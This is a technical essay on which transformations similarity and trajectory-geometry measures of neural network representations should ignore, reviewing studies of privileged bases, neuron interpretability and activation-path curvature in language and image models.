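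The theorem requires at least M + 1 possible answers, where M is the number of units in the layer before the readout. A language model with tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary has enough, but a ten-class image classifier with 512 final units does not. The theorem also covers only that layer, and only models whose predictions match exactly. In experiments, Roeder and colleagues found that the final representations of trained models came closer to being linear transformations of each other with more data, larger networks and further training.

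Normalisation can narrow the result. In a language model with RMSNorm, every vector that reaches the readout has the same length once we absorb the gains. The matrix A must then preserve that length for every activation vector, and if the vectors are varied enough, only a rotation does so.

The main objection to requiring invariance to the largest class is that the measure can then distinguish very little. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves that a similarity score with this invariance cannot distinguish between representations whose activation vectors are linearly independent. This independence is possible whenever a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With three inputs and three units, for example, such a representation X is an invertible 3 × 3 matrix, and the map A = X⁻¹ turns it into the identity matrix. Any two such matrices are therefore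 equivalent, whatever the networks have learned.

Using more inputs than units avoids this problem, because the measure can still depend on the column space of X, the set of all patterns of values across the inputs that a linear readout can produce. But some convolutional networks have layers with more units than there are training images.

A prompt's path through GPT-2 Small has 12 steps in 768 dimensions. If these steps are linearly independent, some invertible linear map turns them into the steps of any other path with 12 linearly independent steps, however long or bent that path is. A measure that is invariant under all invertible linear maps therefore can't distinguish such paths by length or bending.

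### Rotations and uniform rescaling

Kornblith and colleagues demand invariance only under rotations and uniform rescaling, mainly because gradient descent responds to the relative scale of different directions.

For example, in linear regression, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along a direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the variance of the inputs along that direction. With η = 0.5 and variances of 1 and 0.01, ten steps leave 0.1 per cent of the error along the first direction and 95 per cent along the second. Rotating the inputs moves these directions but keeps their variances, so the error shrinks at the same rates as before. Stretching the inputs to equalize the variances would remove the difference in speed.

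A similar argument covers nonlinear networks. Suppose we insert a fixed rotation between a layer's activations and the next layer's weights. If the initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent Gaussians with equal variance, the distribution of possible training runs stays the same. An arbitrary linear map would change it.

Kornblith and colleagues also observe that networks trained from different random weights develop similar large principal components. Distances between inputs depend mostly on these components, so the distances are similar across networks too. A score that is invariant under all invertible linear maps ignores this regularity because it gives matches in large and small components equal weight.

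Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, tested how well rotations align separately trained networks. They trained ten small convolutional networks and ten larger ResNet18 networks on each of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each layer, they fitted maps with orthonormal columns from every network to a shared space, then checked the fit on other images. At the last layer before the output, the shared representation explained 91 per cent of the variance in the small networks on CIFAR-10 and 89 per cent on CIFAR-100. The fit was worse in early layers and in ResNet18, so rotations account for only part of the difference between networks in those cases.

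Lu and colleagues also prove that two representations are rotations of a shared one exactly when their Gram matrices are equal. A measure of a representation is therefore rotation-invariant exactly when it can be computed from the Gram matrix, which determines all distances between inputs.

The argument from training is weaker for transformers, which researchers usually train with Adam. This optimiser divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. If the gradient is (3, 4), Adam's first step points along (1, 1). If we first rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), the step points along the gradient. Plain gradient descent steps along the gradient in both cases.

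Rotation invariance also doesn't match the symmetries of ReLU layers, which permit positive per-unit scalings but no rotations except permutations. As Kornblith and colleagues point out, a measure that survives both rotations and per-unit scalings survives all invertible linear maps, because any invertible matrix is a rotation, followed by a scaling of each axis, followed by another rotation. Anyone who reports distances in a ReLU layer has to treat the scale of each unit as a meaningful product of training, even though the network could compute the same function at other scales.

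Training history is not part of the function a network computes, as a supporter of the larger class could point out, but many questions about a trained network concern more than its current outputs. For instance, two networks with the same outputs but differently scaled activations will generally change differently under the same further training.

### Permutations and the privileged basis

A pointwise nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which distinguishes the unit axes from other directions and makes them what researchers call a privileged basis. If individual units have meaning, a rotation-invariant measure discards that information. For example, a rotation can turn the activation vector (5, 0, 0, 0) into (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), which keeps its length at 5 but increases the number of active units from one to four.

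Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether a network can work without its original axes. They took a convolutional network with 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and randomly rotated the first layer's values before the nonlinear function. They then froze that layer, retrained the later ones, and repeated this layer by layer. Retraining did not compensate for the rotations. The error increased about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random weights, and it grew with depth. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time also raised the error significantly.

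This result is compatible with Kornblith and colleagues' argument because the two rotations happen at different places. Kornblith and colleagues rotate the activations after the nonlinear function, where the next weights can undo the change exactly. Brown and colleagues rotate the values before it, and the nonlinear function then destroys information that no later layer can restore. The experiment shows that the axes matter to the computation, but not that each unit stands for something a person would recognise.

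A privileged basis also doesn't have to be the same in every network. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet20 networks from different random weights and searched for the permutation that best matched their units. The correlation between matched units stayed far from 1 and barely changed as they widened the networks by a factor of up to 32. Except at the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones did.

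Earlier work had suggested that wide networks are nearly the same up to the order of their units, because researchers could average the weights of two such networks with little loss of accuracy after a suitable permutation. Brown and colleagues found that averaging works better in wider networks even without any permutation. They attribute much of the improvement to wide networks' robustness to noise.

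Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them and trained the rest from new random weights. The later units of the two networks then matched significantly better, both in ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, and in vision transformers. A unit-by-unit comparison is therefore easier to justify for networks with a common origin than for networks trained independently.

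### Evidence from neurons in language models

In a transformer, the clearest candidates for meaningful units are the neurons in the MLPs, the feedforward hidden layers inside each block. Many researchers had stopped treating them as meaningful units. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, separate models that learn to describe an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, which need not line up with individual neurons.

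Several studies from 2026 reopen the question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) looks at "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation. It estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

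Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and defines a single job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had judged only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures measure different things.

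Part of the disagreement comes from looking at either what activates a neuron or what it contributes. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in an unrelated prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

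Single neurons still do not carry all the useful information. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that changing neurons steers a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such classifiers can combine many units, so some of the information probably lies in directions between the axes.

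*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how few neurons a model needs at a time. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The paper concluded that most neurons have one dominant function, though some mix unrelated ones.

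Counting neurons gives a different result from comparing percentages. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. That check did not include the model Tigges and colleagues used.

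Rankings of neurons by raw activation strength also depend on how each neuron is scaled. In the gated MLPs that Qwen models use, doubling a neuron's activation and halving its output weights moves it up the ranking without changing the model's output. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector would remove this dependence.

All these results concern MLP neurons, so they don't conflict with the freedom to rotate the residual stream. If we rotate the stream and compensate in the weights, every MLP neuron keeps the same activations. Brown and colleagues cite evidence that unusually large features in the stream itself line up with single coordinates, and also evidence that transformers can learn rotationally invariant representations there. The network's function does not require special axes in the stream, but training can still produce them, and Adam's dependence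 on the axes is one possible cause.

### A privileged basis without meaningful units

The axes can matter to a network's computation even if different tasks do not use separate axes. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 cognitive tasks. They then looked for two groups of hidden coordinates, each serving only one of a pair of tasks. In one pair, the first task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the second was to judge which of two overlapping stimuli was stronger.

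They first divided the original units into two groups, one for each task, then searched for a rotation or an invertible linear map that gave a better division. They limited how strongly the linear maps could stretch some directions relative to others. To score each division, they set one group of coordinates to zero and measured accuracy on both tasks. A high score means that removing either group lowers accuracy on its own task but not on the other.

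| Coordinates divided between the tasks | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a learned invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the network with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, the units already divide between the tasks. In the tanh network they do not, and even a search for the best assignment of units reached only 0.08, but a rotation reveals separate parts. A tanh layer's only symmetries are permutations and sign flips, so its axes are privileged. The division between these tasks still lies along other directions, so an analysis of single units would have missed it.

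Searching a larger class of maps could inflate the scores, but Saha and colleagues evaluated the divisions on held-out data. In the softplus network, the linear map also scored slightly lower than the rotation. The best score over all rotations is rotation-invariant, because rotating the activations beforehand leaves the same set of candidates to search. The score for the original units is invariant only under permutations and per-unit scalings.

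### Matching the class to the claim

The three positions answer different questions, so the right class depends on what a researcher wants to conclude from the measure.

| Claim about | Demand invariance under | What the measure can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The input-output function | all invertible linear maps | the column space of X |
| The trained network as it stands | rotations, and uniform rescaling unless absolute size matters | the Gram matrix, up to scale if size does not matter |
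| Individual units | permutations, and any per-unit scalings the layer permits | each unit's activations across the inputs, without its label |

To support a claim about the function a network computes, a measure must be invariant under all invertible linear maps. Testing only the changes that fit within one architecture is not enough, because a network with extra linear maps inserted can compute the same function. Invariance under linear maps is still not sufficient, because two networks can compute the same function even when no linear map connects their hidden layers.

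A researcher making a claim about the trained network has to accept the scale of its activations as part of what training produced. In a ReLU or gated layer, per-unit scalings leave the output unchanged, so it is worth reporting how much they change the measure.

A claim about individual units also needs a measure that changes under rotations. If a number stays the same however we mix the units, we can't use it to tell whether any one of them is special.

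How much invariance a measure needs depends on whether the claim is about a trained network or the function it computes. For example, Pandey and colleagues measured how much the path of activations bends in GPT-2 Small. If the claim is that this model's path bends more on reasoning prompts than on reworded ones, the turning angle must stay the same when the residual stream is rotated. If the claim is that reasoning requires a more bent path, no measure of bending can support it alone, because an invertible linear map can make the same path straighter without changing any output.

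## Path length and curvature of the trajectory of a single input

Applying the same rotation to every point on a single input's path does not change the path's length or curvature, whether the path runs through the layers or along the tokens of a text.

### Why a common rotation changes nothing

If a rotation Q acts on every state, each step vₜ becomes Qvₜ, and for any two steps

(Qvₛ) · (Qvₜ) = vₛᵀQᵀQvₜ = vₛ · vₜ.

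Path length, directness, turning angle and Menger curvature depend only on these inner products, so none of them changes.

The length of a step is the square root of its inner product with itself, and the turning angle between two neighbouring steps also depends on their inner product with each other. The displacement is the sum of all the steps, so its squared length is a sum of inner products between steps. Menger curvature uses the distance between the points on either side of a bend, and the square of that distance is also a sum of inner products.

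*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) relies on this invariance to recognise copied language models by their paths through the layers. Someone who copies a model can easily relabel its hidden units to try to evade such a check. Relabelling the units inside an attention head or an MLP does not affect the residual stream, and relabelling the stream's coordinates permutes every state in the same way, so neither changes the measurements.

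### Two changes that alter the path

A shear that replaces (x, y) with (x + y, y) turns the path (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) into (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1). The new path is longer and straighter, even though the same shear was applied to all three points.

A permutation can distort the path more if it acts on only one layer. Suppose three layers of two units each give the straight path (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0). If we list the middle layer's units in the opposite order, the path becomes (1, 0), (0, 2), (3, 0).

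| | Right-angled path | Same path after the shear | Straight path | Same path with the middle layer swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 2 | 2.41 | 2 | 5.84 |
| Displacement | 1.41 | 2.24 | 2 | 2 |
| Directness | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Turning angle | 90° | 45° | 0° | 150° |
| Menger curvature | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.50 |

A stronger shear, (x + 10y, y), reduces the right angle to 6 degrees. Applying the same invertible linear map to every point can therefore change how much a path bends, but it cannot make a bent path perfectly straight or bend a perfectly straight one. This is because three points lie on a line after the map if and only if they did before.

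Normalisation rules out this shear in a transformer's residual stream, so the shear matters for claims about the function but not for claims about one trained transformer.

Permuting each layer's neurons separately is a problem for plain feedforward networks but not for transformers, because skip connections require all layers of the residual stream to share one rotation.

When the path follows a text from token to token, the same change of basis applies to every point, but it need not be a rotation. In a gated MLP, for instance, each neuron can be rescaled separately without changing the network's output. If two successive steps in such a layer are (1, 1) and (1, −1), doubling the first neuron's activation reduces the turning angle from 90 to 53 degrees. Path length and curvature are usually measured in the residual stream, which avoids this problem.

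### Path length has no natural unit

RMSNorm transformers permit a uniform rescaling of the residual stream, which changes path length and Menger curvature but not directness or turning angle. Raw path lengths of 50 in one model and 100 in another therefore don't indicate which model does more computation.

A formula's name does not show whether it depends on scale. *The Propagation Field* (2026) measures the bending of paths across layers with an average of

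‖vₜ₊₁ − vₜ‖ / (‖vₜ₊₁‖² + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Rotations leave this quantity unchanged, but doubling the stream roughly halves it. It can also be positive on a straight path. The points 0, 1 and 3 on a line give (2 − 1)/2² = 0.25, because the second step is longer than the first. The paper describes the quantity as a proxy for bending and not a strict curvature.

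Scale can change which of two responses gets the higher score. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* proposes a score, StALT, intended to separate correct from incorrect responses. For each token, StALT takes a weighted average, over all layers, of the distance between the token's state and the previous token's state. A layer's weight grows exponentially with how much the token's state changed from the layer below.

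Suppose a response has two layers with layer-to-layer steps of 1 and 2 and token-to-token steps of 3 and 5. The weights are 0.27 and 0.73, so the score is 4.46. A second response with token-to-token steps of 4.5 in both layers scores 4.5. If we double the whole stream, the first response's weights become 0.12 and 0.88 and its score rises to 9.52, while the second response scores 9. Their ranking reverses, although the model's outputs are the same. Dividing the layer-to-layer steps by their average before computing the weights would fix this.

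### Rescaling some layers more than others

A rescaling that varies with depth can bend a path across layers. For example, doubling every state from the second onwards changes the straight path (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) to (1, 0), (2, 2), (2, 4). The length rises from 2 to 4.24, and the path now turns by 27 degrees.

The cosine between adjacent layers' states is 0.71 for the first pair and 0.95 for the second in both versions, because multiplying a vector by a positive number does not change its direction. This cosine compares the states themselves, unlike the turning angle, which compares the steps between them.

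Mazaheri's test showed that rescaling the activations can leave a model's outputs the same, but this requires a multiplier on the skip connection, which ordinary transformers lack. The rescaling preserves the cosine between adjacent layers' activations, but a shear does not.

### LayerNorm leaves the mean of the stream free

In models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, adding the same constant to every coordinate of the residual stream also leaves the outputs unchanged, because every later LayerNorm subtracts the mean before the model uses the stream. In GPT-2 Small, we can do this by adding 1 to all 768 entries of the learned bias in one block's output, which raises every coordinate of the stream by 1 from that point on. A rotation test misses this change because it is a shift, not a change of basis.

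The path across layers, however, now includes an extra displacement of √768 ≈ 27.7 along the all-ones direction. A step of length 10 whose components average zero grows to length 29.5. The adjacent turning angles and the cosines between adjacent layers generally change too.

A constant shift cancels when we subtract one token's state from the next at the same layer. But we can also change a block's output weights so that the shift differs from token to token, again without affecting the outputs. Subtracting each state's mean before measuring removes the shift from both kinds of path, and discards only the mean, which no part of the model uses.

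### Bending across layers

Pandey and colleagues compared five families of 30 short prompts in three small language models. Their average turning angles across layers, converted to degrees, were:

| Prompts | GPT-2 Small | TinyLlama-1.1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 45° | 48° | 41° |
| Changes of wording | 18° | 17° | 15° |

Analogy prompts fell in between, at 31 to 35 degrees, although the paper's abstract gives them the same range as reasoning prompts. In networks with random weights, the differences between families shrank to less than 3 degrees.

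Pandey and colleagues list coordinate dependence as a limitation of their geometry, but this is only partly right for the turning angle. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the residual streams of TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, which use RMSNorm, would not change these angles. The GPT-2 angles should be recomputed with each state's mean subtracted.

The larger doubt is about prompt length, which ranges from 5 to 15 tokens. The path follows the average of all the token vectors. Averaging cancels movements that differ between tokens and keeps the movement they share, so the number of tokens can affect how much the path bends. None of the paper's four controls matches the families by token count. The random-weight control does not rule out an effect of prompt length, because training could introduce one that an untrained network lacks.

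The results for path length are weaker. Pandey and colleagues report that reasoning prompts have longer paths than reworded prompts, but they combine raw lengths from all three models. We could make TinyLlama's residual stream ten times larger without changing its outputs, and its path lengths would then dominate the average. Reporting each model separately, or dividing by each model's average length, would avoid this problem.

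Another finding is that an ambiguous word's representations in different contexts move apart over the layers. This also needs checking, because the text gives a 5.6-fold separation for GPT-2, while the figure caption gives a 6.5-fold separation for "mock data".

### Straighter paths in the middle layers

Research on how paths bend along a text builds on Hosseini and Fedorenko's 2023 study of language models. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, by King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, summarises that study's finding that the turning angle from token to token is near chance in the early layers and smallest in the middle layers, particularly for predictable text. The proposed explanation is that a straight path lets the model predict the next state by continuing in the same direction.

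The average turn expected by chance depends on what we assume to be random. In a space with many dimensions, independent steps in random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the average turn is about 90 degrees. If the states are independent instead, the average turn is about 120 degrees. Consecutive steps share a state, which is added in the first step and subtracted in the second, so the expected cosine between them is about −½.

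*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines straightening as the drop in average turning angle from the first layer to a later one. Each angle compares states within a single layer, so straightening would stay the same even if each layer were rotated differently. No measure of a path across layers has this property.

In the model Gemma-2-27B, straightening on 600 narrative passages peaked between layers 15 and 25, and it was much weaker when the tokens were in random order. Hosseini and colleagues also report Menger curvature, but they first scale every step to length 1. For a turning angle θ, the distance across the bend is then 2 cos(θ/2), and the curvature simplifies to

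2 sin θ / (2 cos(θ/2)) = 2 sin(θ/2).

This version does not depend on scale, but it measures only the turning angle of a bend. Agreement between the two measures is not independent evidence of straightening.

Hosseini and colleagues then tested whether straightening accompanies learning from the prompt. They arranged 36 words on a grid and gave the model random walks between neighbouring words. As the walks grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model favoured valid next words more strongly and its path became straighter. Straightening and the model's scores for valid next words had a correlation of 0.99, but this covers only five context lengths, and both quantities increase with context.

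In question-and-answer prompts with worked examples, by contrast, the path straightened only in parts with an explicit structure, such as a repeated template, and changes in straightness did not correspond to whether the model solved the task. A straighter path is therefore not a general sign that a model has learned from its prompt.

### Does bending affect the prediction?

King and colleagues examined whether bending predicts the model's uncertainty about the next token. They averaged three recent turning angles at each token in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B and compared the average with the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers, at about 0.15, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance.

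They also intervened on the path by moving one token's state at a middle layer by a fifth of the length of its next step and letting the model continue from there. They repeated this 300 times per token for each of several sets of directions. When the moves lay in the plane of the two most recent steps, increases in bending correlated with increases in entropy. They found no reliable relationship for moves in random directions or along the directions in which activations vary most overall, even after matching the sizes of the changes in bending.

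This result supports a link between the path and the prediction, but it suggests that the turning angle is not the cause. The same change in angle had a consistent effect in some directions and none in others, so the effect depends on the direction in which the state moves, which a rotation-invariant angle cannot measure.

In a third experiment, King and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on bending in two middle layers. These models had slightly lower entropy than ordinary ones on three datasets and similar prediction error. Rewarding bending raised entropy on two of the three. The comparison used only sentences whose paths bent less under the penalty and more under the reward, so it does not estimate the effect on text in general.

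GPT-2 XL and Pythia both use LayerNorm, so these angles depend on the mean of the residual stream, which the models don't use. One can easily check how much the mean affects the angles in practice.

### Standardising the coordinates breaks rotation invariance

He and colleagues found that the trajectory in Qwen3-4B straightened at the ends of sentences in written stories, both from word to word and across layers. Tortuosity across layers also fell.

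The two sets of measurements have different invariances. For paths across layers, He and colleagues used the unmodified hidden states. For paths from word to word, they first standardised each hidden dimension over the story, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This standardisation depends on the choice of coordinate axes, so rotating the basis can change the word-to-word measurements.

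The path (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) shows the effect. Its two coordinates have the same standard deviation, so standardising them keeps the turn at 90 degrees. If we first rotate the path by 45 degrees, it runs from (0, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) to (0, 1.41). The standard deviations are now 0.33 and 0.58, and standardising widens the turn to 120 degrees.

Standardising would be useful in a layer where each unit can be rescaled separately. The residual stream can be rotated instead, so the word-to-word result could differ in an equivalent copy of the same model. Repeating the analysis after several random rotations would show whether the dip at the ends of sentences remains.

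The result across layers does not have this weakness, but it may partly reflect punctuation. He and colleagues average the vectors of all the tokens in a word, including an attached full stop. The vector for the last word of a sentence therefore usually includes punctuation, unlike the vectors for most other words.

### Longer texts take less direct paths

Directness usually falls as a path gets longer, even if the way it moves stays the same. Suppose a path has n steps of equal length.

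| Type of path | Directness | With 100 steps | With 400 steps | Average turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0° |
| Independent steps in random directions | about 1/√n | 0.10 | 0.05 | about 90° |
| Independent states around a fixed centre | about 1/n | 0.01 | 0.0025 | about 120° |

Independent steps in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so n steps of length 1 end about √n from the start. If the states are independent instead, the start and end are about as far apart as any two neighbouring states, so the displacement stays constant while the path length grows with n. The average turning angle does not depend on n in any of these cases.

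Language models often write longer solutions to harder problems, so the paths for hard problems will be less direct whether or not the model reasons about them differently.

Gjølbye and colleagues measured how much this matters. They compared six models trained for reasoning with matching models that had only ordinary instruction training. Each model attempted 500 problems in each of three areas: competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. They rated each problem's difficulty by how often 32 models solved it.

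They recorded the residual stream at five layers and computed the directness of each solution's path. For each model and layer, they fitted a line relating directness to the logarithm of the number of tokens. They then subtracted the fitted value from the measured directness and correlated the remainder with problem difficulty. A positive correlation means the paths for hard problems are more direct than the model's usual path for a text of that length.

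In programming, the median correlation between difficulty and directness for the reasoning models was −0.73 before the correction and +0.41 after it. The corrected medians for all three areas were:

| Problems | Reasoning models | Matched models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Directness doesn't change when the same rotation or uniform rescaling is applied to every point on the trajectory, so the correlation of −0.73 would pass any test based on those changes. But the correlation mostly reflects the length of the models' answers, and a reader could mistake it for evidence that reasoning models wander on hard problems.

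The corrected figures also limit what we can conclude about reasoning training, because the reasoning models differ clearly from the matched models only on programming problems. On satisfiability problems, both show nearly the same link. Gjølbye and colleagues describe the change of sign as common to all three areas, but in mathematics the reasoning models' median is close to zero and the matched models' median is still negative.

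### How much depends on the length correction

Difficulty and length rise together, so any error in the fitted length curve can look like an effect of difficulty. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore tried three other corrections. Replacing the logarithm of the token count N with 1/√N gave almost the same ordering of models as the original correction (rank correlation 0.96). Taking logarithms of both directness and length gave an unrelated ordering (−0.003), and comparing solutions within bands of similar length largely reversed the original ordering (−0.62).

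The gap between reasoning and matched models in programming remained under all four corrections, but its size varied. This supports the existence of a gap more strongly than it supports the figure of +0.41 or any ranking of individual models.

Their second measure was the standard deviation of Menger curvature along the path, which shows how unevenly the path bends. In programming, its corrected correlation with difficulty had a median of about −0.5 for reasoning models and near zero for the matched models. Menger curvature depends on scale, but a uniform rescaling multiplies all of a model's values by the same factor, so rank correlations within that model don't change. The median correlation for reasoning models ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four corrections, and the measure still varied with length after the main one, though Gjølbye and colleagues regard it as more stable than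 directness.

Other checks support the programming result. The median correlation for reasoning models was positive at all five layers. It was +0.40 among correct solutions and +0.10 among incorrect ones, so differences in accuracy do not explain all of the correlation. The correlation was already present in the first tenth of the text.

The one remaining difference between the groups is how the end of the reasoning was identified. Most reasoning models mark it, but Gjølbye and colleagues had to infer it for the matched models from signs such as the start of a block of code. Moving this boundary changed the correlations by an average of 0.009 for reasoning models and 0.09 for the matched ones. Both changes are small compared with the gap in programming.

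### What produces the more direct paths

The cause of the programming result is unknown. Gjølbye and colleagues tested whether it comes from the model's representation of difficulty. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they removed the directions that let a linear predictor estimate a problem's difficulty. The predictor lost nearly all its accuracy, but the correlation between difficulty and corrected directness changed only from 0.4829 to 0.4828.

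That test is weaker than it looks because it removed only three of 3,584 directions. A path's length barely depends on any three directions unless the path moves mainly along them. Removing single random directions had a similarly small effect.

A stronger test pushed the model's states along the difficulty direction as the model generated text. The correlation did not rise or fall steadily with the size of the push, and pushes in random directions gave similar results. The difficulty direction therefore probably does not control the shape of the path, at least in this model.

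In the four reasoning models trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, the link was associated with sentences in the solutions that marked a change of strategy or expressed doubt. This association does not show that changes of strategy make a path more direct, because the same generation process produces both the text and the path.

### Other ways to control for length

*Geometry of Divergence* has the same confound, because failed conversations run longer than successful ones. The paper numbers the turns so that failed and successful conversations can be compared at the same turn, which controls for length in turn-by-turn comparisons. However, its main comparison averages the cosine between successive steps over each whole conversation, so the averages for longer conversations include more late turns. If paths reverse more often late in a conversation, failed conversations will have lower averages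 just because they are longer.

Comparing only responses of similar length controls for length more directly. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, the number of tokens was a competitive predictor of whether an answer was correct. StALT still separated correct from incorrect answers within groups of similar length, in a test of one model, Qwen3-4B, on one set of mathematics problems. Length therefore does not explain all of the score's success in that test, although the score still depends on the arbitrary scale of the stream.

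## Path length and curvature when each point is a whole layer or checkpoint

Relabelling the units of a single layer in a feedforward network changes the length and curvature of the path across its layers. Comparisons between checkpoints from different training runs have the same problem.

The remedy is to describe each layer by something that contains no unit labels, then measure the path through these descriptions. One is the Gram matrix XXᵀ, the table of inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs. Rotations leave this matrix unchanged, so each layer can be rotated differently without changing the path. The layers can also have different numbers of units, because the Gram matrix has one row and one column per input.

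The method needs many inputs, because for a single input the Gram matrix is just one number, the squared length of its activation vector.

### Layers as points on a sphere

Lange and colleagues first subtract each unit's mean over the inputs, which removes any constant shift. They then divide the Gram matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which removes the overall scale. If we treat the entries of this matrix as coordinates, every layer lies on a sphere of radius 1, and the distance between two layers is the length of the arc between them:

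d(X, Y) = arccos⟨G̃_X, G̃_Y⟩.

Here G̃ is the centred, normalised Gram matrix, and the brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. This sum is centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score. It lies between 0 and 1 for Gram matrices, so no two layers are more than 90 degrees apart.

As an example, take four pictures: a dark animal, a light animal, a dark vehicle and a light vehicle. A "brightness" unit responds to them with (1, −1, 1, −1), and a "kind" unit with (1, 1, −1, −1). A "match" unit, which is positive for dark animals and light vehicles, responds with (1, −1, −1, 1). Suppose that a network's first layer contains only the brightness unit and its last layer only the kind unit. The path between them depends on the middle layer:

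| Middle layer | First step | Second step | Path length | Directness | Turning angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and kind | 45° | 45° | 90° | 1 | 0° |
| Brightness and kind, units swapped | 45° | 45° | 90° | 1 | 0° |
| Brightness and kind, kind unit doubled | 76° | 14° | 90° | 1 | 0° |
| Match only | 90° | 90° | 180° | 0.5 | 90° |

Swapping the units or rotating each layer separately doesn't change this path. Neither does rescaling each layer uniformly by a different factor, although that bends a single input's path. But the path still depends on the scale of each unit. Doubling one unit moves the middle layer along the arc, even though a ReLU network could compensate by halving that unit's outgoing weights.

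Lange and colleagues measure the turning angle at each layer using the flat space that touches the sphere at that layer. The internal angle is the angle in that space between the directions towards the previous and next layers, and the turning angle is 180 degrees minus the internal angle.

Some distances between representations satisfy the usual axioms for a distance but cannot support this kind of geometry. For example, if equivalent representations are at distance 0 and all others are at distance 1, the path length only counts how many times the representation changes. Lange and colleagues therefore also require that the distance between two points equal the length of the shortest path between them, as it does when distance is measured along the surface of a sphere.

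### Trained image networks take indirect paths

Lange and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-14, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Each step on the path was one residual block, a group of layers bridged by a skip connection. They also placed the raw pixels on the sphere as the path's starting point and the correct labels as its destination. They wrote each label as a row with a 1 in the column for the correct class.

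Nearly all the turns were close to 90 degrees, and only the later blocks moved towards the labels. Before training, successive blocks moved away from the pixels without getting closer to the labels. Training made the path slightly more bent, as the internal angles started slightly above 90 degrees and moved closer to 90. Lange and colleagues had expected training to straighten the path.

They also split each step into progress along the shortest path to the labels and deviation at right angles to it. For every 0.1 radians of progress, a block deviated by about 0.3 radians, so its direction was about 72 degrees off the shortest path. This ratio was similar in ResNets and in VGG networks, which have no skip connections. Deeper networks made less progress and deviated less per block, and wider networks deviated less than narrower ones of the same depth.

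Lange and colleagues found that ResNets of different widths and depths followed roughly the same path when compared at the same fraction of their depth. In VGG networks, progress along the path depended more on the absolute number of layers.

Unrelated steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so right-angled turns don't necessarily mean the blocks are organised in any special way. Lange and colleagues point out that this does not explain why the path was straighter before training. Perhaps untrained blocks all change the representation in a similar way, and training makes their changes more varied.

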